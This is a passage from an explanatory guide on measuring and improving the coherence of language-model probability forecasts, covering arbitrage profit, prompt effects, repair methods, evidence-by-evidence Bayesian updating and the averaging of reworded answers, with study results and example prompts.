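Andrews and Sarkar turn this into a number, the arbitrage profit. Let pᵢ be the forecast for event i and bᵢ the bettor's stake on it, negative for a bet against the event. Let mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. Then

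arbitrage profit = max over stakes of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ (mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The bettor chooses stakes that add up to at most 1 and give the largest gain in the worst outcome. In the ticket example, the bettor stakes half a unit on each event and gains 0.05.

Their worked example uses an unusually incoherent set of answers about z, a stock's next daily return divided by the standard deviation of its last 60. A model gave 0.4000 for z between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for z between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for z between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the whole for 0.2722, keeping 0.0111 whatever z turns out to be. If z falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third on one part and pays out a third on the whole. If it doesn't, all three tickets are worthless.

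The arbitrage profit also measures how far a set of forecasts is from being coherent. It is the smallest limit on the change to any single forecast that still allows the whole set to be made coherent. Here, raising each part by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 closes the gap of 0.033. A profit of 0.002 therefore means that the set can be made coherent by moving each forecast by at most 0.2 percentage points. Adding questions can raise the profit but never lower it, so comparisons between models are fair only on the same questions.

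### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible values of z into four ranges, with edges at −1, 0 and 1, which can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. They drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, giving 100 stock-days. They asked the model each question in a separate conversation, as if the questions came from different users. The study made 365,100 queries, including all the variations below.

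As the first section reported, the 15 models differed far more in arbitrage profit, from 0.002 to 0.199, than in Brier score. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest profit, which means it would have had to move some of its answers by about 20 percentage points to become coherent. The sample was large enough to separate 101 of the 105 pairs of models by profit, but only 32 by Brier score. Measuring coherence is a quick way to tell models apart, at least on this task.

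Incoherence grew when the questions were more closely linked. The researchers compared sets of eight questions, four about one stock and four about two stocks at once. In some sets, the four joint events together made up one of the single-stock events, which imposes an extra rule on the probabilities. Profit was 0.00097 higher in those sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

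The measure also works for questions that nobody can score yet. When the researchers asked about a single day two, five or ten years ahead, GPT-OSS-120B's profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times its profit for the next day.

### How the prompt changes coherence

Using GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, Andrews and Sarkar then changed one part of the prompt at a time.

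| Change to the prompt | Effect on arbitrage profit |
| --- | --- |
| Add how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count them itself, start from the proportions and then use judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
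| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Higher for most remarks |

The counts gave every conversation the same starting figures, which were already consistent with one another. When the model did the counting itself, it had to go through 60 numbers again for each of the 14 questions and then adjust the result. Different counting errors and adjustments in each conversation would explain the worse coherence, although the study did not test this. It is safer to calculate past frequencies in a program and put them in the prompt.

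Andrews and Sarkar tested seven remarks and report six that significantly raised the profit. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a remark giving a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Mentioning having had coffee that morning also had a significant effect. If a guess of 70% moves every answer a tenth of the way toward 70%, forecasts of 35% for an event and 65% for its opposite become 38.5% and 65.5%, which add up to 104%. It is therefore better to leave the user's own guess out of the prompt.

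These effects look smaller next to the differences between models. A tenfold increase would raise GPT-OSS-120B's profit to about 0.02, a tenth of Mistral Small 3.2's. The tests covered one model and one kind of question, and Andrews and Sarkar report the effects on coherence but not on accuracy. A headline could make the forecasts less coherent but more accurate. Averaging five answers to each question lowered the profit only modestly, so random variation did not cause most of the incoherence.

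### Asking everything in one conversation

With all 14 events in one query, the model could see how they were related and make its numbers add up, and the remaining incoherence was about as large as rounding alone would produce. A binned forecast is equally coherent with fewer numbers, because the user asks only for the probabilities of the four ranges and a program adds them up to get the other ten events. For the unemployment question, the five bins are enough for the first four checks in the opening table, without further questions.

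Jhang also compared separate with joint questions in Experiment D, which was about conjunctions. Its main part used 20 short descriptions of people, each paired with a statement that fitted the person and one that was less likely. For example, Tomasz was a keen hiker who writes down every bird he sees, and the statements were that he belongs to a birdwatching club and that he drives a long-haul truck. The models gave the probability that each statement was true, that both were true and that at least one was true, either in four separate conversations or in one.

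Jhang calculated the conjunction excess, which is the probability that two statements are both true minus the probability of the less likely one, and should never be above zero. Asking about the statements separately gave a higher excess than asking about them together in all four configurations that Jhang tested for this difference.

| Configuration | Separate minus joint (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
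| GPT-6.1 Sol | +2.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +2.30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | +3.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | +3.34 |

All four differences are statistically significant, but they are smaller than the 5 points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning had an average excess below zero even when asked separately, so the differences don't show that the models usually broke the rule in that format. The joint prompt put the related statements side by side and also removed the variation between conversations, so the experiment can't show which of these lowered the excess.

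Asking related questions together does not help every system. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. For each of 160 short texts, they asked ten related questions about which of three labels applied. When Jev answered the questions one at a time, its probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" added up to a total that was off from 100% by an average of 6.4 points. The average was the same when all ten questions went into one request. Jev's design is not public, but it may answer each question without regard to the others, whereas a chatbot that writes its answers one after another can take the earlier ones into account.

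Jev gave coherent answers to a multiple-choice question about the three labels because its probabilities for the options always add up to 100%. When it judged each label in a separate yes/no question, the probabilities added up to 114% on average. Li and colleagues also ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, and the results further support using stated numbers. The sum of its stated probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 100% by 12.2 points on average, compared with 29.3 points for its token probabilities.

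Asking related questions together hides disagreements that could have warned the user. A model that misreads the question can produce 14 perfectly coherent numbers that are all wrong. *From Prompts to Posteriors* therefore treats coherence within one chat as a weaker requirement than coherence across separate chats. It is better to ask in one conversation when the user needs a set of numbers to use, and to ask the related question in a new conversation when the user wants to check a number they already have.

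### Is a coherent set a better set?

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended work by de Finetti to prove that, under any proper score, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens. No alternative scores better than a coherent set in every outcome.

If a model forecasts a 40% chance of a rate above 4.0% and a 70% chance of a rate of 4.0% or lower, replacing these forecasts with 35% and 65% makes them sum to 100%.

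| December rate | Squared errors of 40% and 70% | Squared errors of 35% and 65% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 4.0% | 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.850 | 0.4225 + 0.4225 = 0.845 |
| 4.0% or lower | 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.250 | 0.1225 + 0.1225 = 0.245 |

The coherent pair is better by 0.005 in both cases, or 0.0025 per forecast. In general, the improvement in average Brier score that a repair can guarantee equals the average squared distance to the nearest coherent set, so it can't exceed the square of the arbitrage profit. For a profit of 0.199 the limit is 0.04, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst Brier scores in Andrews and Sarkar's comparison. For a profit of 0.002 it is 0.000004. Repair may be worthwhile for very incoherent forecasts, but it offers almost no improvement for nearly coherent ones.

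The guarantee also applies only to the set as a whole, so the repair can make an individual forecast worse. For example, lowering a forecast from 40% to 35% makes it worse if the event's rate is above 40%. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* gives a similar guarantee, with the same restriction, for a step-by-step repair that enforces coherence only within groups of related events.

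A simpler explanation for the correlation between coherence and accuracy is that better models tend to do well on both. Paleka and colleagues compared their measure of incoherence with Brier scores for forecasters built on 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used one set of questions from forecasting platforms and another that a model wrote from news articles. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters were less accurate.

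| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction check | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Rewording check | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Scores on a general knowledge exam, which involves no forecasting, predicted forecasting accuracy almost as well as all ten checks together. The condition check predicted it much better, perhaps because the model has to work out how one event affects another. But this check was the best of ten on a small group of forecasters, so its lead may be partly luck. Incoherence was common even on easier checks. On 58% of the platform questions, o1-mini's probabilities for a question and its negation were at least as incoherent as a pair of 50% and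 60%.

Paleka and colleagues measure profit differently from Andrews and Sarkar. They treat the forecasts as prices from an automated trader that pays out according to the logarithmic score, which gives more weight to conflicts near 0% and 100%. For example, the pair 50% and 60% scores 0.010 and the pair 89% and 1% scores 0.057, although both pairs add up to a total 10 points away from 100%.

### Why repairs often fail to improve accuracy

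Paleka and colleagues also built a repair method, ArbitrageForecaster. It generates questions related to the original, collects the model's forecast for each, and finds the coherent prices that would earn the largest guaranteed profit against those forecasts. It then returns the price for the original question. For a question and its negation, this amounts to averaging the two implied probabilities of the same event on the log-odds scale. A forecast of 70% for "4.0% or lower" implies 30% for "above 4.0%", and averaging that with the direct forecast of 40% gives a repaired forecast of 34.8%.

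The researchers tested this repair on GPT-4o mini, in some versions repeating it up to four times. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks that the method used, especially negation, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. This is probably because a model answers a question and its negation using the same knowledge, with the same gaps, so combining the answers removes only the errors that differ between them. A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass the negation and rewording checks by answering 50% to every question.

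*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* considers a case where a repair can improve one forecast and worsen the other. In the election example from the first section, with 40% for a win by at least one point and 50% for a win by at least five, the nearest coherent pair is 45% and 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the repair makes it worse. The pair's total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, but that doesn't help someone who only wanted to know about a win by at least one point.

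The paper used 1,587 ForecastBench questions to test methods for improving forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. A model wrote the related questions, and only the original questions counted toward the Brier score. The table shows four of the methods.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in incoherence of totals that should be 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move the forecasts to the nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
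| Have an untrained model reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of the original question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Have a trained model reconcile them | −9.3% | −86% |

Of these four methods, the two that removed incoherence completely did worst on accuracy, and one of them made the forecasts less accurate than before. Averaging ten runs, which does not aim at coherence, improved accuracy more than twice as much as moving to the nearest coherent set. The trained model, which read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers, lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, its improvement fell to 2.7%. The reasoning for one forecast may contain a fact that the others missed, so it can show which number to trust. Training this model requires many questions with known outcomes. Someone without them can do something similar by reading the reasoning in both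 conversations when two forecasts conflict.

### Asking about each piece of evidence

Related questions can also be about the evidence instead of the event. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, have a model judge one piece of evidence at a time, without seeing the rest, and leave the forecast to a program. The method works in four steps:

1. The program sets a starting probability from past data. If there are none, the model estimates one without seeing any evidence.
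2. For each item, the model reports in words whether it supports or opposes each possible answer, and where the information came from.
3. The program keeps one item per source and converts the words to numbers with a fixed table.
4. The program combines these numbers with the starting probability using Bayes' rule.

For an answer that is either true or false, strong support means that the evidence would appear with probability 85% if the answer is true and 15% if it is false. This multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or 5.7. If the unemployment rate rises in 20% of months, the starting odds of a rise are 0.25, and one item of strong support raises them to 1.42, a probability of 59%. Counting a second article that reports the same figure would raise the probability to 89%, so the method groups items by source to avoid double counting. The full method also asks for each judgment up to ten times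 and gives less weight to those that vary.

Chen and colleagues compared this with a direct forecast from the same evidence, on 347 tasks and with five models. Only 157 of the tasks were forecasting questions. The rest were research questions rewritten as multiple choice or numerical estimates. LEAP improved accuracy for all five models, but the Brier score for only three. The score for Grok 4.20 Fast fell from 0.297 to 0.192 and for GPT-5.4 mini from 0.274 to 0.210. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved slightly, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were slightly worse. (These scores average over the answer options, so they are not comparable with those for yes/no questions.)

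A smaller test with GPT-5.4 mini on 60 tasks shows where the gain came from.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct forecast | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Direct forecast, given the same starting probability | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Average of two such forecasts | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| LEAP without repeated judgments | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
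| LEAP without a starting probability | 0.281 | 0.213 |

LEAP used about as much text as averaging two direct forecasts, so extra computation doesn't explain its lead. The starting probability was essential, since without it LEAP did worse than a direct forecast. On the forecasting questions in this test, LEAP scored 0.214, against 0.284 for the direct forecast.

Part of the gain probably comes from making forecasts less extreme. In the smaller test, LEAP cut GPT-5.4 mini's overconfidence by more than half, but Chen and colleagues did not compare it with moving the direct forecasts toward the middle. The five models are also small or inexpensive, and stronger models may need less help. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that when a problem supplies the probabilities, modern reasoning models can apply Bayes' rule exactly. Forecasting questions rarely supply them, so a strong model could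 still overrate weak evidence or count one report twice.

The result contrasts with that of Schoenegger and colleagues, whose "Bayesian reasoning" prompt made forecasts worse. That prompt had the model revise its own probability after each item, whereas LEAP has a program do the updating. The program can also show what each item contributed. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a forecast of the next daily high of Apple's share price, the program rejected an item because the model had mistaken an analyst's price target of $190 for an estimate of the next day's price. The final estimate was $250.16, and the actual high was $249.41. The direct forecast of $249.00 was closer, but it did not show what each item contributed.

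The fixed table is a weak point. In the invented unemployment data from the section on frequencies, new claims for unemployment insurance went up in 70% of the months when the rate rose and in 32.5% of the others. That multiplies the odds by 2.2 rather than 5.7 and gives 35% instead of 59%. On Chen and colleagues' tasks, halving or doubling the strength of all the evidence on the log-odds scale raised the Brier score only to 0.217 and 0.214, so the exact values may not matter much on average. For a single forecast with one or two important items they can matter a lot, and it is better to use past data where they exist. Where they don't, a simplified version of the method needs one prompt for each item:

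> Question: will the US unemployment rate for December 2026 be above 4.0% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first release, due on 8 January 2027?
>
> Here is one piece of evidence: (add one item, with its date).
>
> Do not forecast the rate. Judge only whether this evidence would be more likely to appear if the December rate turns out to be above 4.0%, or if it does not.
>
> End with two lines in exactly this form, choosing one of the five labels and naming whoever first published the information:
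>
> Evidence: STRONGLY FOR/WEAKLY FOR/NEUTRAL/WEAKLY AGAINST/STRONGLY AGAINST
>
> Source: NAME

A program can then drop repeated sources and adjust the odds, for example by multiplying them by 5.7 for strong support and 2 for weak support, and dividing by the same numbers for opposition. The 2 is a guess, and the user should adjust both numbers once enough forecasts have resolved.

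## Repeating, rewording and averaging

A model may put the chance of a December rate above 4.0% at 35%, then answer 33% when the user sends the same prompt again and 45% when the user rewords the question. Averaging several answers removes some of this variation, but it matters how the user gets them. The answers in this table are invented.

| Request | Answers | Why they differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
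| The same prompt in five new conversations | 33%, 35%, 35%, 35%, 37% | Random variation between replies |
| Five wordings, each in a new conversation | 25%, 40%, 35%, 45%, 30% | Random variation and the effect of the wording |
| Five estimates in one answer | 20%, 28%, 35%, 42%, 50% | The model writes down a range, and each estimate depends on the ones before it |

Answers vary randomly because models pick their words partly at random, searches can return different articles, and the computation is not perfectly repeatable. Users generally can't change the last of these. Jhang (2026) measured the variation in *Hearsay or Fact?*, a single-author preprint from October, by asking models the same questions about everyday scenes twice. The two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for the small open model Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

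A model can give exactly the same answer each time it is asked, as GPT-OSS-120B did on 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions. Repeating the prompt then adds no information, so the user has to change the prompt to find out how stable the answer is.

### Why the average scores no worse

Suppose the five wordings produce the answers in the table. Their average is 35%.

| Forecast | Brier score if the rate is above 4.0% | Brier score if it is not |
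| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 30% | 0.4900 | 0.0900 |
| 35% | 0.4225 | 0.1225 |
| 40% | 0.3600 | 0.1600 |
| 45% | 0.3025 | 0.2025 |
| Average of the five scores | 0.4275 | 0.1275 |
| Score of the average forecast | 0.4225 | 0.1225 |

The average forecast beats the average of the scores by 0.005 in both cases. This follows from an identity that *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* takes from a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby:

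score of the average = average score − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average.

The last term is 0.005 here and can never be negative, so the averaged forecast can't score worse than a randomly picked answer would on average. It can score worse than the best answer, which is the 45% forecast (0.3025) if the rate is above 4.0%, but the user can't know in advance which answer will be best.

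Averaging probabilities guarantees a Brier score no worse than the average of the individual forecasts' scores. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that this guarantee also holds for the logarithmic score, but not when forecasts are averaged as log-odds. For example, 1% and 60% average to 30.5% as probabilities and to 11% as log-odds. If the event happens, the 11% forecast has a Brier score of 0.79, worse than the two forecasts' average score of 0.57.

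The paper still favors averaging log-odds on one benchmark, where this worked well partly because failed runs distort the average less. If four runs return 2% and a program records a fifth, failed run as 50%, the average is 11.6% on the probability scale and 4.3% on the log-odds scale. Discarding the failed run is simpler than switching scales.

### Errors that every answer shares

If the true chance is 35% and the five answers are 35%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%, their average is 45%. Averaging removes the 0.005 penalty that comes from the spread but leaves a penalty of 0.10² = 0.01, because the answers are 10 points too high on average. Averaging more answers with the same bias would not reduce the remaining penalty.

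If each answer has a shared error b and an independent random error with variance s², the error in the average of k answers adds b² + s²/k to the expected Brier score. Averaging therefore removes 1 − 1/k of the random part, which is half with two answers, 80% with five, 90% with ten and 93% with fifteen.

*AIA Forecaster* drew 50 forecasts for each question and calculated the Brier score for averages of different numbers of forecasts. The score fell sharply between one forecast and five, and modestly between five and 15.

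*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search, which lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. If the runs were independent, a single run was typically about 10 percentage points from the model's average forecast, and unlimited further runs would lower the score by only another 0.001. GPT-6.1 Sol's repeated answers in Jhang's study suggest a typical distance of only about 2 points, which would make the gain from averaging about 25 times smaller. Web search probably accounts for part of this difference, since each run can find different evidence.

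Averaging repeated or reworded forecasts can reduce the error they share only if something else also changes, such as the evidence or the model. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* tested every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

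The score in that study gives 0 points to a constant forecast of 50% and 100 to perfect foresight. Leaving out Grok 4 and choosing the best remaining team lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model individually. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because the two made very similar forecasts and either could replace the other. The best team was chosen on the same 113 questions used for scoring, and the study reports no margins of error, so the exact team is less reliable than the general finding that adding a dissimilar model helps more than adding another answer from a similar one.

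Averages across models can also be too cautious. Suppose an event has a starting probability of 50%, and two models each find a different, independent piece of evidence that raises it to 75%. Each piece triples the odds, so both together raise the probability to 90%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 75%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reviews research showing that an average can need recalibration even when every forecast in it is calibrated. Repeated answers to one prompt rest on the same evidence, so this doesn't justify pushing their average away from 50%.

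### Telling wording noise from persistent incoherence

When a model gives conflicting answers to related questions in separate conversations, collecting more answers may remove the conflict. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), an October preprint, used the law of total probability to test whether it does for seven models.

On the unemployment question, a model could say that new claims for unemployment insurance have a 40% chance of rising in December, and that the unemployment rate has a 50% chance of being above 4.0% if they rise and a 25% chance if they don't. These answers imply a 35% chance that the rate will be above 4.0% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 25%). If the model answers 45% when asked directly, its forecasts are inconsistent.

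Potash's questions had exact answers. In one, three sources had reported on whether an invented textile plant would close, and the model had to judge how far to trust them from their track records. One source, a newspaper, had a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant had an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper was careful and a 37.4% chance if it was careless, or 30.7% overall. Each model gave the overall probability and its components in separate conversations. The gap was the log-odds of the overall probability the model gave directly minus the log-odds of the one implied by its components. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

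Potash asked 60 of the questions in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Two invented questions show how asking in several wordings separates the two kinds of gap.

| | Gap, wording 1 | Gap, wording 2 | Gap, wording 3 | Average gap | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question A | +0.45 | 0.00 | −0.45 | 0.00 | 0.2025 |
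| Question B | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.40 | +0.30 | 0.0100 |

The gaps average 0.30 in size for both questions. On question A they cancel out across wordings, so the model is unstable but not consistently incoherent. On question B the direct answer is higher than the components imply in every wording.

The wording noise σ is the square root of the variance, averaged over all questions. The persistent part is

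√(average of the squared average gaps − σ²/3).

The subtraction is necessary because three noisy gaps rarely cancel exactly. Even when the model has no consistent gap, the square of their average has an expected value of σ²/3. If every question looked like A, the noise would be 0.45 and the persistent part zero (a negative result counts as zero). If every question looked like B, the noise would be 0.10 and the persistent part 0.29.

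| Model | Average size of gap | Persistent part (95% interval) | Wording noise | Error of direct answer, gap up to 0.1 | Error of direct answer, gap above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
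| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

All figures are in log-odds. The persistent part can exceed the average gap, as it does for DeepSeek V4-Pro, because squaring gives more weight to a few large gaps.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap and nearly the same noise, but averaging should help GLM more. Combining the persistent part with the noise that remains after averaging gives these typical gaps:

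| Model | 1 wording | 3 wordings | 10 wordings | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The contrast is less certain than it looks because the two intervals for the persistent part overlap between 0.10 and 0.25. Potash also asked each wording only once, so "wording noise" includes the variation that would come from repeating the same prompt.

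In every model, larger gaps between two answers went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is partly arithmetic, because two answers can't be far apart unless at least one is far from the truth, but the gap is still a useful warning. The evidence is weaker for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, because the last column of the main table covers only two and four cases for them, respectively.

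The gap between the direct and implied answers doesn't show which is more accurate. When it was above 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its components implied and Gemini's lower, but most of the persistent part of the gap differed from question to question, so a fixed correction wouldn't work either.

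### Five estimates in one answer

Asking for several estimates in one prompt takes fewer calls than repeating the question. Jhang's two studies tested a prompt that requests five probability estimates, each with a weight for how likely the model thinks that estimate is. A program then takes the weighted average. In an example from the November preprint, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which average to 1.9%. Its direct answer to the same question was 2%.

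The October study measured how models respond to new information. Each item described a scene, such as people in a photograph, and made a statement about it. The model gave the probability of the statement, first without and then with an extra sentence that human annotators had judged to make the statement more or less likely. The table shows six of the 15 configurations (combinations of a model and its settings). An extreme answer is one of at most 5% or at least 95%, and movement is how many percentage points the probability moved, on average, in the direction the annotators expected.

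| Configuration | Extreme answers, one number | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one number | Movement, five estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |
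| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |

Extreme answers became rarer in all 15 configurations, and movement shrank in all but Claude Sonnet 5.5. The loss was small for the strongest models and severe for some small ones.

Neither change is clearly good or bad, because the scenes have no correct probabilities. Smaller movement would improve a model that overreacts. But the averaging itself is a problem for forecasts of rare events. Estimates of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% have a plain average of 7.6%, even if the model's best single estimate is 2%.

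The five estimates in one reply are also closer to a statement of uncertainty than to five separate attempts at the question. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates within a reply had a standard deviation of 7.6 points, while its separate replies varied by about 2 points.

Jhang's November preprint used problems with exact answers, so it could measure errors. Four models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6) answered two kinds of problem. One was to find the probability of a condition given the evidence, as in the medical test described earlier. The other was to combine the success rates of two groups. Half of those prompts gave the equivalent failure rates instead, which should not change the answer. The table shows average errors in percentage points.

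| Way of asking | Error, evidence problems | Error, group problems | Difference between success and failure wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| One number after working through the arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Five estimates with weights, weighted average | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |
| The same five estimates, weights ignored | 10.56 | 2.18 | 4.11 |

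Asking for weights raised the three figures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points compared with asking for five estimates alone. Using the weights the model had already given, instead of ignoring them, changed the figures by only 0.05 to 0.07 points, so the harm came from asking for the weights. This may be because choosing numbers and weights together is harder, but Jhang did not test this.

Five weighted estimates had lower error than a single number on the group problems, by an average of 5.76 points across the four models. The gain came from Gemma 4, whose error fell by 31.5 points, while the other three models' error rose by an average of 2.8 points.

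Results on biases were mixed too. Asking for five estimates cut Qwen3-8B's anchoring index for an irrelevant number from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. When Jhang told gpt-oss-120b that an event had happened and asked for its probability, which should be 100%, the five-estimate format moved the answers about 10 points further from 100%.

Both studies are single-author preprints, and neither used real forecasts, but their evidence is enough to advise against replacing separate answers with five weighted estimates in one reply without testing the change first.

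Asking a model for estimates in separate conversations is closer to the research on people than asking for five estimates at once. Jhang's October preprint cites a 2008 study by Vul and Pashler, in which the average of two guesses from one person was more accurate than a single guess. In 2009, Herzog and Hertwig reduced the error of the average by having people assume that their first estimate was wrong before making another. Jhang notes that these guesses were separate in time and fairly independent, whereas a model writes its five estimates in one reply.

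### Repeating or rewording

With a fixed number of answers, it is usually better to spread them over several wordings. Suppose each wording shifts a model's forecasts by its own amount, typically 5 points, and random variation adds another 5 points to each answer. If the user takes six answers in all, the typical error from these two sources is:

| Wordings | Answers to each | Typical error of the average (points) |
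| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.9 |

Averaging six answers reduces random variation equally in every row, but the effect of wording averages out only if the wording varies. If wording has no effect, using six wordings is no worse than repeating one.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared these ways of dividing six answers, and similar ones for twelve, on trivia questions in *Mapping from Meaning*. For example, one paraphrase of "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" asked who succeeded him. They found that sampling across paraphrases made the variation among a model's answers a better guide to whether it was right, without making the answers less accurate. Their result concerns how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, so it doesn't show that paraphrasing improves a Brier score.

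The Prophet Arena experiment comes closer to that. Averaged over its five models, a single wording scored about 0.175, and the average of the forecasts from all four wordings scored about 0.173. By the identity above, the four forecasts were typically about 5 percentage points from their average. The gain is small, but averaging takes almost no extra work for someone who planned to ask four times anyway.

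Synonyms may not be the most useful change. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that ordinary paraphrases left a model's probabilities mostly stable, while placing the evidence before the definitions of the possible answers disturbed them more. The order of the information is therefore worth varying as well. Here are five versions of the question:

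> 1. What is the probability that the US unemployment rate for December 2026 is above 4.0%? (Data after the question.)
> 2. (Data before the question.) How likely is it that the US unemployment rate for December 2026 is 4.1% or higher?
> 3. Estimate the chance that the US unemployment rate for December 2026 is above 4.0%. (Data after the question, oldest figures first.)
> 4. (Data before the question, newest figures first.) What is the probability that the US unemployment rate for December 2026 is 4.0% or lower?
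> 5. Will the US unemployment rate for December 2026 be above 4.0%? Give the probability that it will. (Data after the question, newest figures first.)

Every version also needs the rule about the Bureau's first release and the same answer line as the main prompt. The program subtracts the answer to version 4 from 100%, as it does when combining Yes and No answers. A paraphrase must not change the event, so "Will unemployment rise in December?" would not be a valid version.

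### How many answers to buy

The gain from averaging depends on how far a single answer typically is from the model's average forecast. This table shows the expected improvement in Brier score over a single answer.

| Typical distance | 3 answers | 5 answers | 10 answers | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 5 points | 0.0017 | 0.0020 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
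| 10 points | 0.0067 | 0.0080 | 0.0090 | 0.0100 |

A reasonable rule is to ask three versions of the question, once each, in new conversations, and average the answers if they are within 2 or 3 points of one another. If they are further apart, the rule is to ask the other two versions and average all five answers. Ten answers are worthwhile only if the answers vary by 10 points or more and the decision is important. Because three answers can agree by luck, someone with many questions should measure how far apart the answers typically are on about 20 of them, then use the same number of answers for every question.

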